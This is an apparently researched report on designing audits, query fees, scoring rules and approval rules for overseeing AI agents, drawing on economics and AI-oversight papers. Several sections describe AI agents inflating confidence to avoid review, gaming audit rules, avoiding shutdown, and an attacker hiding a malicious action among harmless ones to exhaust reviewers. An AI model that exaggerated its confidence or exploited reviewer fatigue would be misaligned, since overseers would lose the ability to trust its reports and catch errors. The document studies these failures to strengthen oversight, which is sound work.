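Behaviour can change abruptly when the audit rate crosses the level that makes lying pointless. In an example with two equally common types, Das and colleagues set the payments at 1 and 2, the penalty for a false high claim at 4 and the price of an audit at 1. If the overseer audits slightly less than 25% of high claims, everyone makes a high claim and the overseer averages about 0.25 per agent. If it audits slightly more than 25%, everyone is honest and the overseer averages about 1.875. Each further percentage point of auditing lowers this average by only 0.005, so an overseer that is unsure of the exact threshold should audit slightly more than it thinks necessary.

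Enforcing full honesty isn't always best for the overseer, though. In simulations with three types of agent, when most agents were of the highest type, the overseer did better by letting every agent claim to be. Stopping the few liars would have required auditing many honest agents. Auditing confident reports has the same problem when most of them are accurate.

### How many audits are enough

Suppose that, out of 1,000 coding agents, 500 have code that passed few tests, 300 have code that passed most, and 200 have code that passed all. If every agent is honest, the rates in the top row of the table require about 175 audits. But if all 1,000 claim that every test passed, 175 audits cover only 17.5% of them, and a lying agent gets 3 − 0.175 × 4.5, or about 2.2, on average. An honest agent whose code passed most tests gets 2, so no lying agent has a reason to become honest.

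The overseer needs capacity for more than 222 audits to rule this out. With that capacity, a false claim of "all" is worth less than 2 even when everyone makes it. Das and colleagues' rule then works through threats. The overseer does its normal 175 audits as long as the claims match the numbers it expects. If too many agents claim "all", it moves every audit to that claim, and agents do better by claiming "most", which it no longer checks. If the numbers are wrong in some other way, it audits nobody, and everyone goes back to claiming "all". Neither kind of lying can last, which leaves honesty as the only stable outcome.

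An overseer would have little desire to carry out the threat to audit nobody, so the rule relies heavily on the overseer's commitment to it. It also relies on agents that reason through its consequences. Agents that learn by trial and error might instead alternate between the two false claims.

With a fixed budget, audit rates must depend on how many agents make each claim. If the overseer can buy any number of audits at a set price, Das and colleagues prove that adjusting the rates to the observed claims is no better than announcing them in advance. Each agent's incentives depend only on the audit rates it faces, and any behaviour that a flexible rule can produce is also stable under some fixed set of rates. The proof assumes enough agents that no single claim affects the totals, and that moving to a higher claim raises the payment by at least as large a percentage as it raises the penalty.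 The coding example meets the second condition, since going from "most" to "all" raises the reward by 50% and the penalty by 29%.

### When the overseer can only grant or refuse

Sometimes an overseer can't fine anyone and can only decide who gets something. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman's *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2014) considers this case, again with a dean who has one job to give and departments that all want it. Here the departments have no evidence to show, but the dean can pay to check a claim.

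The best rule names a favoured department in advance. That department gets the job without a check unless another department's claim passes a set level. In that case, the dean checks the department whose claim is highest after subtracting the cost of checking it, and gives it the job if the claim is true.

Suppose there are two departments, each with a candidate whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each check takes 0.08 off the dean's payoff. The favourite's candidate is worth 0.5 on average. If the rival's candidate is worth 0.4, the better of the two is worth 0.58 on average, which leaves 0.5 after the check, the same as choosing the favourite's candidate unchecked. So the dean should start checking when the rival's claim reaches 0.4. This rule gives the dean an average of 0.608, compared with 0.587 from always checking the higher claim and 0.5 from never checking.

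No department gains by exaggerating, because the favourite wins by default whatever it claims, and no department can win because of its claim unless the dean checks it. The dean makes at most one check, however many departments apply. An overseer choosing between several agents' versions of a program could likewise keep a default version unless another agent claims a large enough improvement and a test confirms it.

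Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, credit that paper with reviving research on checks without payments. They consider an overseer who divides a resource, such as carbon permits or computing time for AI agents. Every agent wants as much as possible, but the overseer wants to give each one only what it needs, which only the agent knows. The overseer can check only a fixed number of agents, fewer than the total.

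An agent that claims less than a cut-off gets the cut-off amount and is never audited. The overseer chooses at random which of the other claims to audit, and larger claims are more likely to be chosen. Of the agents making these claims, those that pass an audit get everything they asked for, those that fail get nothing, and those that aren't audited get less than they asked for. An honest agent with a large claim therefore does better if it is audited, much as Border and Sobel's taxpayers did.

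The audit rates again make all lies equally attractive. In an example with two agents and one audit, the cut-off is about 0.16 when needs range from 0 to 1. Any lie must be worth 0.16 on average, because an agent can get that much without risk. A claim that brings 0.32 when unaudited must therefore have a 50% chance of being audited. The overseer has to choose at random, because if both agents make large claims, it can check only one of them.

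### Auditing the least confident agents

An overseer who can run only a few audits may be tempted to use them on the agents that report the least confidence. This finds more errors than random audits do if the less confident reports are wrong more often. Language models' confidence reports are often far from accurate, but that alone doesn't make them useless for deciding which agents to audit first.

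Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, had models play Contexto, a game in which players search for a hidden word and see each guess ranked by how close it is in meaning. The models guessed repeatedly, and a program kept the best guesses as starting points for new ones. With each guess, the model also stated the probability that the guess would rank in the top 100. When the hidden word was "fever", one model gave a probability of 80%, but its best word ranked 5,053rd. The game could grade nearly all of the 12,249 reports without human help.

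| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Overstated by a factor of | Chance that a success had higher confidence than a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 4.8 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 6.1 | 0.72 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 9.3 | 0.63 |

The last column measures how well confidence distinguishes a random success from a random failure, with 0.5 being no better than chance. Gemma did best on this measure, although its stated probabilities were the furthest from the truth in percentage points. If an overseer audits only Gemma's work, this exaggeration doesn't change the ranking, because doubling every stated probability keeps them in the same order.

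Auditing the least confident reports first can fail when the overseer ranks reports from different agents together. Suppose a careful agent is right 90% of the time and says so, while a careless one is right 70% of the time but claims more. They do equal amounts of work. If the careless agent claims less than 90%, the overseer audits it first and finds 30 errors in every 100 audits. If it claims more than 90%, the overseer audits only the careful agent and finds 10. Auditing at random would find 20. Auditing the least confident reports therefore becomes worse than auditing at random once one agent exaggerates more than the other by a margin larger than the real difference in their accuracy, which is 20 percentage points here.

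The models in the Contexto experiment would produce this reversal. Qwen failed slightly less often than Ministral but was much less confident on average, so an overseer that pooled their reports would mostly audit Qwen. The experiment gave neither model a reason to exaggerate, since the program chose which guesses to keep by their rank in the game and ignored the reported confidence.

The overseer can rank each agent's reports separately, or use a signal that the agent doesn't write. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) computes the probability that a second language model assigns to an agent's actions. This probability predicted which actions were correct with scores of 0.64 to 0.77, on the same kind of scale as the last column of the table. Its advantage over the agents' stated confidence was greatest where that confidence was close to useless, at 0.51 to 0.53, and it didn't do better on every kind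 of task.

### Measuring accuracy with a few audits

An overseer that also wants to know how often its agents are right overall needs random audits. If it audited only doubtful reports, it would never learn how many confident ones were wrong. To estimate a model's accuracy, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, group its answers by stated confidence, audit answers at random within each group, and weight each group's results by the group's size. The estimate is right on average even if the stated confidence is badly wrong, because the confidence is used only to assign answers to groups.

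The test used GPT-5.5, which answered 80.5% of a set of exam questions correctly. With 200 audits, the estimate of its accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points if every confidence group got the same number of audits, and by 2.5 points if larger groups got more. A plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, so using the confidence reports helped only a little when larger groups got more audits, and made the estimate worse when the audits were divided equally. All eight models in the study were overconfident on average on questions that included images. Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated, was overconfident by 10 points.

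Another way to get more from a limited number of human audits is to have a second model judge the answers and use the audits only to measure the judge's mistakes. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a model and a judge on the text questions, and only six needed fewer human audits than checking the answers directly. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human audits as direct checking. When most answers are right, a judge that accepts nearly everything has high accuracy but does little to identify the wrong ones.

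Measuring a judge's mistakes once and applying the same correction to every agent can also give wrong results. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis in which three AI judges recognised 84–88% of successes on the shortest web tasks but only 18–48% on the longest. An agent that takes many steps would therefore look worse than it is. In simulations with four agents, applying one correction to all of them never ranked them correctly in 250 attempts, and one agent's success rate was off by about 25 percentage points on average. With random human audits, the average error stayed below 0.3 percentage points for every agent.

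### A limit on missed errors

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines confidence scores with random checks to limit the share of errors that nobody reviews. Either the agent or a separate model gives each decision a score. A reviewer sees every decision that scores below a threshold and a random sample of the rest. The paper calls both kinds of review audits, but in this report's terms, a review is a query if it happens before the action and is triggered by a report of doubt.

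The threshold moves whenever a reviewer finds an error. Suppose the overseer is willing to miss 10% of errors and spot-checks 20% of the decisions above the threshold. An error found in a spot check suggests that about four more went unnoticed, so the threshold rises by a large step, say 0.175. An error found below the threshold shows that the reviews are catching errors where they are expected, so the threshold falls slightly, by 0.005. The rises and falls balance out when one error in eight lies above the threshold. Spot checks find a fifth of those, which leaves 10% of all errors unreviewed.

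With these settings, the expected share of missed errors is within 2.5 percentage points of the target once the agent has made 1,000 errors. This guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are wrong or deliberately misleading. In tests on harmful requests to language models, with human ratings standing in for the reviewer, the share of missed errors was close to the target on one dataset and slightly above it for some methods on another.

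The method limits the share of errors that go uncaught, so an agent that makes twice as many errors will have twice as many go uncaught. Gibbs and colleagues also offer a version that limits uncaught errors as a share of all decisions, which suits an overseer that cares about total harm. Both versions assume that the reviewer is always right.

### Tired reviewers

Real reviewers make mistakes, and they probably make more when they have too much to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a program that watches a coding agent and decides which actions a person must approve first. The simulated person catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each additional review, until it reaches 20%.

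| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the person reviews too few actions, dangerous ones go ahead without approval, and if they review too many, they get tired and miss dangerous ones. This pattern follows from the assumed fatigue, which Turan hasn't measured in people. The miss rates are also high because most of the 125 actions in the simulation were hard cases, which the watching program rated poorly.

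In the running example, fatigue changes which queries are worthwhile. Suppose the overseer corrects a wrong action with probability r when the agent asks, and otherwise approves it. The overseer still loses 0.5 on each query but now avoids an expected loss of 5 × r × (1 − p), so its preferred cut-off becomes 1 − 0.1/r. The cut-off is 0.9 for a perfect reviewer, 0.8 for one who catches half of the errors, and 0.5 for one who catches a fifth. An agent with a belief of 0.6 should ask the first two but not the third. Each query also tires the reviewer for the next one, so the overseer should include that fatigue in the loss it assigns to a query.

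An attacker can exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a cautious program that sent 88% of routine actions for approval let the attack through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A program that sent only 26% of routine actions stopped the attack every time until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

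An agent that can make unlimited queries could tire the overseer in the same way. A query fee discourages this. The earlier rule, which has a bonus but no fee, protects the overseer much less, because an agent loses very little by making unnecessary queries.

Even fresh reviewers may disagree. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. The actions they disagreed on may have no clearly correct label for an always-correct reviewer to give.

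### Agents that react to the audits

Auditing the least confident reports works badly once agents adapt to it. If audits can lead to penalties, agents have the same reason to hide doubt as they would have under a query fee without audits, and ranking reports by confidence no longer separates good work from bad.

An agent that inflates its confidence can't bias Choi and colleagues' estimate, though it can make the groups less useful, because its answers already exist when the overseer draws its random sample. The estimate describes only those answers, so the overseer needs a new sample if the agent changes its behaviour afterwards.

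Random human audits protect Ameur and colleagues' estimates for the same reason: the overseer controls who gets checked. They also provide a running estimate that the overseer can check after every task and stop at any time. The running estimate requires the agent's success rate to stay constant, so it can fail if the agent learns from the audits or the developer updates the agent.

Gibbs and colleagues allow the agent's decisions and scores to depend on everything that happened before, including earlier audits, as long as the agent can't predict the next spot check. But if the agent gives every decision the highest score, the scores carry no information, and the overseer has to review about 90% of the decisions to keep missed errors at 10%. Honest confidence reports reduce the reviewers' work, but the rule gives the agent no reason to provide them.

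The economic rules do supply one, because they are designed for agents that respond to the audit rates. Das and colleagues also cover an overseer that doesn't know how common each type of agent is. It tries different audit rates in successive rounds, and its average shortfall compared with the best fixed rates roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. In every round the agents see the rates and respond in whichever stable way is worst for the overseer. They don't plan ahead, though, so the result doesn't cover agents that behave well for a while to make the overseer relax its audits.

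These rules also need audits that reveal whether a claim is true, which is possible for test results but not for beliefs. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with beliefs, in a setting where agents inflate their confidence to win work, but its guarantee holds only if the choice of what to audit doesn't depend on the reports. An overseer would lose that guarantee by concentrating its audits on the lowest or highest reports.

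Training responds to the rewards an agent receives, not to the announced audit rates. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* proves that, if the training program subtracts the group's average reward and doesn't rescale the result, an audit rule affects the average training step only through each answer's probability of being audited multiplied by the change in reward the audit would cause. The average step therefore doesn't depend on whether the program draws each audit separately or picks a fixed number of answers at random from each batch. A single step can still differ a lot from the average when audits are rare.

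Several agents learning together are harder to predict than one. In *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026), agents learn under audits whether to report unsafe tasks or stay silent. In one experiment, they initially stayed silent 95% of the time. Two ways of dividing the same audit budget provided the same total deterrence in theory, but unsafe completions ended at 33% under one and 99% under the other. Quadrupling the budget under the better division almost eliminated unsafe completions, but in half of the runs the agents also completed almost none of the legitimate tasks.

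## An agent that chooses between asking and acting

The overseer starts an audit, but the agent usually starts a query and has to decide whether its doubts justify the fee. A company that has secretly dumped chemicals faces a similar decision when it can confess and pay a reduced fine. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how large the reduced fine should be.

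In their model, the authority inspects a random share of the companies that stay silent and fines any that it finds guilty. A company that confesses pays a smaller sum and avoids inspection. A guilty company will confess if this sum is no more than the full fine multiplied by the chance of inspection.

Suppose the full fine is 1,000 and the chance of an inspection is 10%. A guilty company that stays silent pays 100 on average, so the authority can set the fine for confessing at 100. Dumping then costs a company 100 on average whether or not it confesses, so the lower fine doesn't encourage more companies to dump. But the authority no longer has to inspect those that confess. If 300 of 1,000 companies dump chemicals and confess, the authority needs only 70 inspections, instead of 100, to deter the rest with the same 10% chance of inspection.

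For an AI agent, the query fee f takes the place of the reduced fine. The agent will ask if the fee is no more than its average penalty for acting alone, that is, if

f ≤ aF(1 − p),

which is the running example's cut-off rule in another form. The saving on audits carries over too. With a 10% audit rate, the overseer would audit 10% of all tasks if the agent did everything alone. With a cut-off of 0.9, the agent asks about four tasks in five, and the overseer audits only 2%.

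Every guilty company knows it is guilty and so faces the same expected fine, which means one reduced fine works for all of them. Agents differ in how much doubt they have, so a single query fee leaves only those at the cut-off indifferent between asking and acting. Agents with more doubt are better off asking.

A query fee can discourage careless work that leaves the agent in doubt, just as the reduced fine still discourages dumping. If the agent could settle its doubts by running a test, a fee of 0.5 would give it a reason to try that before asking, while free queries would not.

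Kaplow and Shavell also consider the work of handling confessions. The authority has to handle every confession, but it collects fines only from the silent companies it catches. Here, a query lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.5 and saves a tenth of an audit, worth 0.05. Queries are therefore worthwhile only because they correct the agent's action, and an overseer that merely recorded the agent's doubts would do better without them.

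If every guilty company confesses, any company that inspectors punish for staying silent is innocent and was punished by mistake. Blameless agents can be penalized too, even when audits are perfect. If every agent with a belief below 0.9 asks, each penalty falls on an agent that was right to act alone but had bad luck, so a developer shouldn't treat those penalties as evidence of dishonesty.

Kaplow and Shavell think the reward for confessing is often too small in practice. Suppose the penalty for an error is 50, audits catch one error in ten, and the overseer halves the penalty for any agent that admits its error. The agent still has no reason to admit an error, because it would lose 25 by doing so and only 5 on average by keeping quiet.

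### Why an unsure robot waits for permission

The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needs no fines, because the robot wants whatever the human wants, though it doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching the robot off is worth 0 to both of them.

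Suppose the action is worth 1 if it is right and −4 if it is wrong, as in the running example, and the human can tell which. If the robot waits, the human allows the action only if it is right, so waiting is worth p on average, where p is the robot's probability that the action is right. Acting at once is worth 5p − 4. When p is 0.9, the robot can expect 0.9 from waiting and 0.5 from acting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human always chooses well, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot learns which it is from the human's choice, and free information can't make a decision worse on average.

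Asking doesn't reduce the robot's payoff in this game. If a question reduced both players' payoffs by 0.5, the robot would do better to act without asking when its belief is above 0.875, and to give up without asking when its belief is below 0.5. The upper threshold is lower than the running example's 0.9 because the human here can only stop a wrong action, not replace it with the right one.

Overconfidence can keep the robot from asking, just as a high cost can. Suppose the robot thinks it is right with probability 0.99 when the true probability is 0.6. It expects to gain only 0.04 by asking instead of acting, so it won't ask if the cost is higher than that, even though the true gain is 1.6 before subtracting the cost.

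The robot also has less reason to wait for a human who makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly one time in ten, the robot should act without asking once its belief that the action is good exceeds about 0.97, even when asking takes no time or effort. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off.

A designer could make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, so that it waits more readily. In one set of calculations, this made the robot less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

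The result also relies on the robot's model of human preferences. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* recounts how Carey and others pointed out that the result can fail if a faulty model gives the robot the wrong probabilities. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework behind the game. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Carey's case for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component works.

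The game also lasts only one round. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* notes that a robot with more work ahead of it would lose something by being shut down, because it could no longer act or learn.

### A game in which asking is a burden

Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game includes a penalty for asking and also gives the human a choice. At each step, the agent chooses to play (carry out its proposed action) or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses to trust the agent or oversee it. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can change or stop the action. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

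The human can't override an agent that acts without asking, and there are no audits. Overman and Bayati have in mind work that people can't feasibly interrupt, where safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

The main guarantee applies to a *potential game*, in which the two players can have different rewards but one function, the potential, captures both players' incentives. If only one player changes its behaviour, that player's expected reward changes by exactly as much as the potential.

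The guarantee also assumes that asking is a burden on the human. The human's expected reward can include, besides the potential, a part that depends only on the agent's behaviour, and this part must not fall when the agent plays instead of asking. If the agent gains 2 by switching from asking to playing, the potential rises by 2 and the rest of the human's reward doesn't fall, so the human gains at least 2. The agent therefore can't benefit from acting more independently while making the human worse off.

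The burden assumption already contains most of this conclusion, since it amounts to requiring that switching from asking to acting be at least as good for the overseer as for the agent. In the running example, with a fee of 0.5, a penalty of 10 and a 10% audit rate, an agent with a belief of 0.6 gains 0.1 by acting instead of asking, while the overseer loses 1.5, so the assumption fails. If the overseer raises the penalty to 50, both lose 1.5 and the assumption holds. If the overseer instead cuts the fee to 0.1, the agent loses 0.3 and the overseer still loses 1.5. The assumption then fails even though the agent prefers to ask, so the assumption is stricter than it needs to be.

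Overman and Bayati also allow each player's reward to differ from a shared reward by up to κ per step. A switch that benefits the agent can then lower the human's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight both players give each step relative to the one before. This limit can be very loose. In one version of their grid experiment, the agent lost 0.05 in reward each time it asked, and the human lost 0.5 each time they oversaw. With κ at 0.5 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 200, the equivalent of four unsafe moves. The players did much better than this limit, learning to avoid unsafe moves completely. The agent asked on about 40% of steps, and the human oversaw about 32%.

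A larger experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants operate simulated email accounts, smart locks and trading services. In one scenario, the user wants everyone invited to a party by email to have access to the house from 8 p.m., but doesn't say when access should end. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one to play the agent and the other to play the human. Both received the same reward, which fell by 3 when the agent asked, by 3 when the human oversaw, and by 18 to 50 for a safety violation.

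| Type of step | Asking and overseeing early in training | Agent asks after training | "Human" oversees after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | about 85% each | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe | 40–50% each | 3.9% | 2.7% |

These are averages over ten training runs. On 30 scenarios the models hadn't trained on, the average reward rose from about −20 to 8.4.

The high starting rates probably helped, because the game has more than one stable outcome. The agent loses 3 by asking if the human never oversees, and the human loses 3 by overseeing if the agent never asks. Two players that start out never asking and never overseeing therefore have no reason to change alone. For shared rewards, Overman and Bayati prove that if safe behaviour is possible, there is a safe pair of strategies with the least possible oversight, and that neither player can improve on it while keeping it safe. They don't prove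 that training will find it. Their models started close to it, with instructions to ask or oversee when a step looked risky.

In the party scenario, granting access to the wrong guests has an expected penalty of 32. Asking about the guest list is therefore worthwhile only if the "human" oversees at least about 10% of the time.

The experiment didn't test whether an agent would hide what it knew, because both models read the same description of each step and the training program penalised every violation.

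### A question that nobody acts on

In Tong's version of the game, each player has private information. The warehouse robot knows whether the shelf bracket is sound, and the operator knows how to weigh speed against safety. Both players still receive the same reward, which reflects the operator's priorities.

In Tong's example, an operator who cares about safety values retrieving an item at 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is broken. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is broken, so the retrieval seems to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. A question costs 100 and overseeing costs nothing.

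The operator would stop the robot only if the chance of a broken shelf were above 34%. An operator who treats questions as routine will still think the chance is 30% and let the retrieval go ahead. The robot expects this, so it has no reason to spend 100 on a question. It carries out a retrieval it knows is dangerous, even though it has the same goals as the operator.

The outcome is better when the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only if the shelf is broken. The operator can then infer from a question that the shelf is certainly broken, and an operator who cares about safety will stop the retrieval. The robot doesn't know whether its operator cares about safety, but asking is worthwhile if the probability is above 100/840, or about 12%, and the robot puts it at 50%. The operator's initial estimate of 30% no longer affects the decision, and the shared understanding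 is worth 96 per retrieval on average.

This works only if the robot doesn't also ask about sound shelves. If it asked every time, the operator would learn nothing from a question. Tong suggests making questions scarce so that they are informative. A query fee can help with that and also protect the overseer's time.

Repetition can also solve the problem. After enough accidents, the operator will learn that the robot's proposals are dangerous. Alternatively, the robot can ask a question that the operator will ignore, so that the operator takes the next one seriously. The first dangerous retrieval still goes ahead, and the benefit comes one round late. If the robot values each round 10% less than the one before, asking in this way is better than never asking when the chance that the operator is safety-minded is above about 13%, instead of 12%.

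A robot can sometimes serve its operator better by acting without asking. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 40% chance that a shelf is broken and would stop any retrieval the robot asked about. If the robot knows the shelf is sound, it does better to go ahead. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, find that an AI agent with private information sometimes does best to avoid shutdown, even if it shares the goals of a perfectly rational human. More communication never reduces what the two can achieve together, but limited communication can make the agent defer less. An overseer therefore can't judge how well an agent serves it by how many questions the agent asks.

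### An agent that bears only part of the loss

The robots in the off-switch game and the warehouse bear the full loss from an error because they share the human's reward. In the running example, when the penalty is too small for the audit rate, the agent bears only part of that loss but still bears the full loss from asking.

| Share of the loss the agent bears | Running example: beliefs at which it asks | Off-switch game with questions at 0.5: beliefs at which it asks | Warehouse: chance of a safety-minded operator needed for it to ask |
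|---|---|---|---|
| All | below 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.875 | 12% |
| Half | below 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 24% |
| A fifth | below 0.5 | none | 60% |

With a fifth of the loss, the off-switch robot never asks; it gives up if its belief is below about 0.44 and otherwise acts. The warehouse robot also stays silent, because it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the operator cares about safety. A question from it would still be a reliable warning, since asking carries a penalty and gains the robot nothing when the shelf is sound. But the operator could no longer take silence to mean that the shelf was safe.

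If questions are free and the human always chooses well, the off-switch robot has a reason to wait however small its share of the loss. The size of that share matters once the robot is rewarded for acting. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for every action it carries out, right or wrong, and nothing when the human stops it. If it waits, it loses that reward for each wrong action, so it will wait only if its average penalty for an error is more than 1.

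The Oversight Game's guarantee allows the human's and agent's rewards to differ somewhat, but it doesn't cover an agent that bears a fifth of the loss and the full fee, because the burden assumption fails. Overman and Bayati also describe a version without shared rewards in which the human can only shut the agent down. That version requires the human to value the proposed action at least as highly as the agent does, but an agent that bears little of the loss will overvalue risky actions.

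Kaplow and Shavell's rule works without a shared reward because the authority bases the reduced fine on what the offender expects to lose by staying silent. An overseer can set the charge for asking in the same way. If the agent bears a fifth of the loss, the overseer can apply the repair from the running example and charge it a fifth of the cost of asking, which restores the 12% threshold in the warehouse. The off-switch robot again asks at beliefs up to 0.875, though it also asks about some unpromising actions that it should abandon. To set the charge, the overseer must know the agent's share of the loss, which depends on how often audits catch errors.

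Alternatively, the overseer can use a separate rule to decide when the agent gets help, as Kiyani and colleagues do for language-model agents. One version of their rule uses the task description to estimate whether help would improve the answer. It also provides help on a random selection of tasks where the estimate is low, because otherwise nobody would find out whether help would have made a difference. In all 12 combinations of model and task type, this version used less help than agents that decided for themselves, and it missed cases where help was needed at about the same rate. Agents may therefore misjudge when to ask even if they have no reason to hide their doubts. But a rule based only on the task description can't account for a problem that only the robot has seen, such as a broken shelf.

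## A confidence report that also grants permission to act

Only the agent can warn of a problem that nobody else has seen, so an overseer may let the agent's own confidence determine whether a query takes place. Some automated systems already work this way. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a set-up in which a language-model agent acts on an answer if the answer's confidence score is high enough, and otherwise a reviewer looks at it first. The score may be the model's own assessment of its answer.

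An overseer can reward accurate reports so that the agent does best by reporting its confidence honestly. But if reporting high confidence also brings *approval*, meaning permission to act without a query, the agent has a second reason to prefer one report to another.

### Paying for an honest probability

A *scoring rule* scores a probability report based on the outcome. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wu (2025) calls a rule *proper* if the average score is highest when the report equals the reporter's belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower average score. A flat payment of $5 for any report is proper, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, but it gives nobody a reason to be accurate.

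Many natural-looking scoring rules aren't proper. Suppose an agent that reports confidence r scores r if its action is right and 1 − r if it is wrong. If it believes its action has a 0.6 chance of being right, its expected score is 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.2r, so it does best by claiming to be certain.

The *Brier score* fixes this by squaring the error. It pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the action is right and 1 − r² if it is wrong. An agent with belief p then averages

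p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r equals the agent's belief p and negative otherwise. An agent with a belief of 0.6 scores 0.76 on average if it reports 0.6 and 0.67 if it reports 0.9. Developers can use such scores as training rewards for language models.

The formula also shows that small exaggerations will be the problem, because the loss from exaggerating is the square of the exaggeration. The loss is 0.09 for overstating a belief by 0.3, but only 0.0001 for overstating it by 0.01.

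### A forecaster with a stake in the decision

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who asks a weather forecaster for the probability of rain. She will hold a ceremony in the park if it is low and rent a banquet hall if it is high. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback. A proper score alone won't keep this forecaster honest, because when the true probability is just below the mayor's threshold, a tiny exaggeration is enough to win the whole kickback.

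The AI agent is in the same position. Let β be its *accuracy weight*, the factor multiplying the Brier score in its reward, and let γ be the value of approval to the agent. In the running example, an approved agent avoids the query fee, so γ = 0.5. Suppose the overseer replaces the old penalty for errors with a Brier score weighted by β = 200. Then γ/β = 0.5/200 = 0.0025.

If the overseer approves every report of 0.9 or more, an agent with a belief of 0.89 can get approval by exaggerating by 0.01. This lowers its expected score by 0.01², or 0.0001, times the accuracy weight, while approval is worth 0.0025 times that weight. An exaggeration of 0.05 would lose as much as approval gains, so every agent with a belief above 0.85 will claim at least 0.9. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the overseer's average payoff falls from 0.55 to 0.5375. Multiplying the accuracy weight by 100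 would narrow the range of beliefs that agents exaggerate from 0.05 to 0.005, but no finite weight would eliminate it.

Boutilier subtracts the expert's stake in the decision from the score. Whenever the mayor rents the hall, she deducts the value of the kickback from the forecaster's pay, so that only accuracy affects the forecaster's total gain. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal has this form, a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. The mayor doesn't have to reveal her threshold in advance, as long as the forecaster trusts her to make the right deduction and can see which decision she took. Keeping the threshold secret without making the deduction would reduce the forecaster's temptation to lie but not remove it. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, scores with this kind of deduction sharply reduced exaggeration by language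 models that could look up the payoff of each report.

An expert might refuse to take part because the deduction can exceed the score, so Boutilier also works out how much extra the decision maker must pay for the expert to take part. This extra payment is small or zero when the two mostly want the same decisions, and largest when their interests directly conflict.

The decision maker also has to know the stake precisely. If the overseer deducts 0.0025 of the accuracy weight when approval is really worth 0.0026, the remaining 0.0001 is enough to offset the penalty for exaggerating by 0.01. A 4% error in the deduction therefore leaves a fifth of the original distortion. Boutilier shows that such misreports do limited harm, because they matter only near the threshold, where the decision maker is nearly indifferent between the options. The score can also be designed to punish misreports most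 heavily there. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) likewise concentrates payments where the decision is most sensitive to the reports.

### Why the overseer's best rule invites exaggeration

An overseer may be unable to make the deduction. A training pipeline may have fixed the score long before, and an agent with no budget can't pay a charge. The agent's preference for acting alone may also come from training, not from a fee that the overseer could cancel. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, ask what an overseer can achieve if it controls only the *approval rule* q(r), the probability that it approves a report of r.

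The overseer announces the rule and commits to it. The agent then chooses the report that maximises

γq(r) − β(r − p)²,

the value of its chance of approval minus the loss of accuracy. The overseer wants to approve agents above its *break-even belief*, which is another name for its preferred cut-off, 0.9 in the running example.

A straight-line rule would distort the reports only slightly. If the overseer approved each report with a probability equal to the report itself, nearly every agent would report 0.00125 more than its belief, and anyone who knew this could subtract it. But an agent with a belief of 0.6 would act alone 60% of the time, and the overseer would average about 0.04 per task, far less than the 0.5 it gets by answering a query every time. No other straight line solves the problem, because the overseer wants to approve no agent with a belief below 0.9 and every agent with a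 belief above it, and a line that is zero up to 0.9 is zero everywhere. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the best rule is therefore never a straight line, unless approval is worth so much to the agent that no rule can sort agents correctly.

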